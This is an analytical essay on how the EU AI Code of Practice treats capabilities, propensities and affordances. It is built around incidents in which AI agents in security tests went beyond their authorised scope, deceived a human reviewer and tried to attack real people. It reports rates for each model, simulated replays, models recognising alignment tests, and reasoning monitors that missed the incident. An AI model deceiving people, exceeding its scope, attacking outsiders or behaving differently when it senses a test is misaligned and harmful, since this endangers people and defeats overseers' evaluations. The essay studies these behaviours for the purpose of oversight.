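The capability was the ability to plan and carry out a long deception alongside the technical work. The runs show that an agent could attempt this, but not that it could succeed. The propensity was the tendency to do it without instructions, since nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The main affordance was the internet connection. Without it, the agents could have had the same tendency but no way to reach outsiders. The inactive classifiers and the lack of live monitoring also fit the Code's third list, as does the reviewer's vigilance, because it is part of the environment the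 model might affect.

In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. The misconfiguration gave the agent no skill or opportunity, but it may have made the agent more inclined to go out of bounds. It is harder to classify than the other contributing factors because the Code has no heading for circumstances that bring out a propensity. It does not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed.

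Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. This shows that the behaviour can occur unprompted and that it was not extremely rare under these conditions. But it is not the rate for any one model, as a breakdown of AISI's figures shows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | about 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | about 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

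If AISI had used Mythos 5 for a larger share of the runs, the overall rate would probably have been higher, even though each model would have behaved the same way. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of good behaviour because, even for the group as a whole, 44 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The usual margin-of-error formulas assume independence, so they would make the 8% look more precise than it is.

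The 8% also does not measure how often these models would do such things for ordinary customers, who get them with the classifiers on. UK AISI wrote that it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was in other contexts. The models had internet access and no classifiers throughout the testing, so the effect of either condition cannot be worked out from the figure.

A regulator who reads only a few transcripts could easily miss unsanctioned actions that occur in 8% of runs. Signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, but five samples would contain no such action about two times in three. The Code also requires signatories to submit any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but they can only submit the runs they have found.

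### Testing the propensity directly

After the incident, AISI built a test of the propensity itself. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models into 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning to find out why a model had stopped before trying this.

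| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason in the model's reasoning for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
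| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, which more skill or better tools might remove. A rate of harmful acts therefore depends on capabilities and affordances as well as propensity, and only the reasons behind the rate help to separate the three. But these reasons come from the models' own reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour.

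Mythos 5 often described the real people it had targeted in July as part of the simulation. It may have lacked the capability to interpret the evidence correctly. Järviniemi and colleagues thought "motivated reasoning" was more likely, because Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models did, and because all the clearly invalid ones supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue.

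The researchers also replayed the incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the reviewer was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run they observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. A tester who had only asked the model questions would have judged it far too favourably.

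### Models that recognise tests

The later Claude models may score better because they are less inclined to attack, or because they recognise an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

Recognising a test involves both a capability and a propensity. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing in 45% of cases, so it could recognise the test far more often than it said so unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had already examined models' "propensity and ability" to distinguish tests from real use, but the Code lists only the ability.

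*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models acted covertly less often when the researchers made them more aware that they were in an alignment test, and more often when they were made less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the test.

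The bias can also go the other way, because a model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may do things it would not do in a real setting. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra's output included statements that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% rate may therefore overestimate how often it would do the same on the real internet.

Anthropic ran similar tests after four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. In one test, the only solution to the task lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models had attempted an attack in at most 1% of runs. The tasks and definitions of harm differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a company that reported only one of them would give the AI Office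 a very different picture of the same model depending on which it chose.

Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It said that designing alignment tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use is an open research problem. This makes it hard for any company to show the external validity that Appendix 3 requires for propensities. Anthropic also found that monitors reading its models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. The Code lists monitoring hidden reasoning as one way companies can watch their models after release.

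### Risk tiers and the decision to release

Under Measure 4.1, signatories set risk tiers in advance for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable, include at least one that the model has not reached, and be "defined in terms of model capabilities". They "may additionally incorporate model propensities", risk estimates or other suitable metrics. Affordances could be included only as one of these other metrics. Signatories may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable for a risk, unless it is one of the four specified risks. Those include loss of control, so signatories must set capability tiers even for that risk.

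CSET also reads the measure as requiring tiers based on capabilities, and points out that companies cannot adjust their tolerance shortly before a release if they have to define the tiers beforehand. This favours starting with capabilities, because a company can commit in advance to stronger safeguards once its model solves a certain set of hacking tasks. A commitment to stay below a certain rate of unprompted attacks means little unless the company also fixes the situations in which it will measure the rate, as the different results for Opus 5 show.

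Under the Code, a company first determines which tier a model has reached, then decides whether the risk is acceptable, taking into account everything it has learned, including any results on propensities. Shevlane and colleagues followed the same order in their 2023 paper, judging a model's danger by its capabilities and turning to alignment when deciding on release. But they wanted very strong evidence of alignment before the release of a highly capable model, which the Code does not require. The company must justify its decision, and could rely on filters and restricted access instead.

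The drafters may have taken this order from the paper, since the two documents have a similar structure and share two authors, but the Code does not cite it. They may also have chosen it because the Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities" and company policies already used capability thresholds. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says companies typically rely on these thresholds alone, without estimating the actual risk. By that account, the Code kept the thresholds and added a duty to estimate the probability and severity of harm, for which propensities and affordances matter.

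The current frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly follow the same order and consider propensity mainly once a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI also depends partly on how much access people give a system. Such access is an affordance, and Measure 4.1 allows affordances in a threshold only alongside capabilities.

Under Measure 4.2, a company that finds a model's risks unacceptable must not proceed until it has reduced them. The model's tendencies can be the reason for that finding. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised.

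This is a propensity, and OpenAI's capability thresholds would not have detected it. The decision is consistent with the Code, but OpenAI had its own reasons for caution after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the decision is poor evidence that the Code changed the company's behavior. Capability still mattered, because OpenAI already had evidence that the earlier Astra model might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and a model with such skills can do far more damage when it strays from its task.
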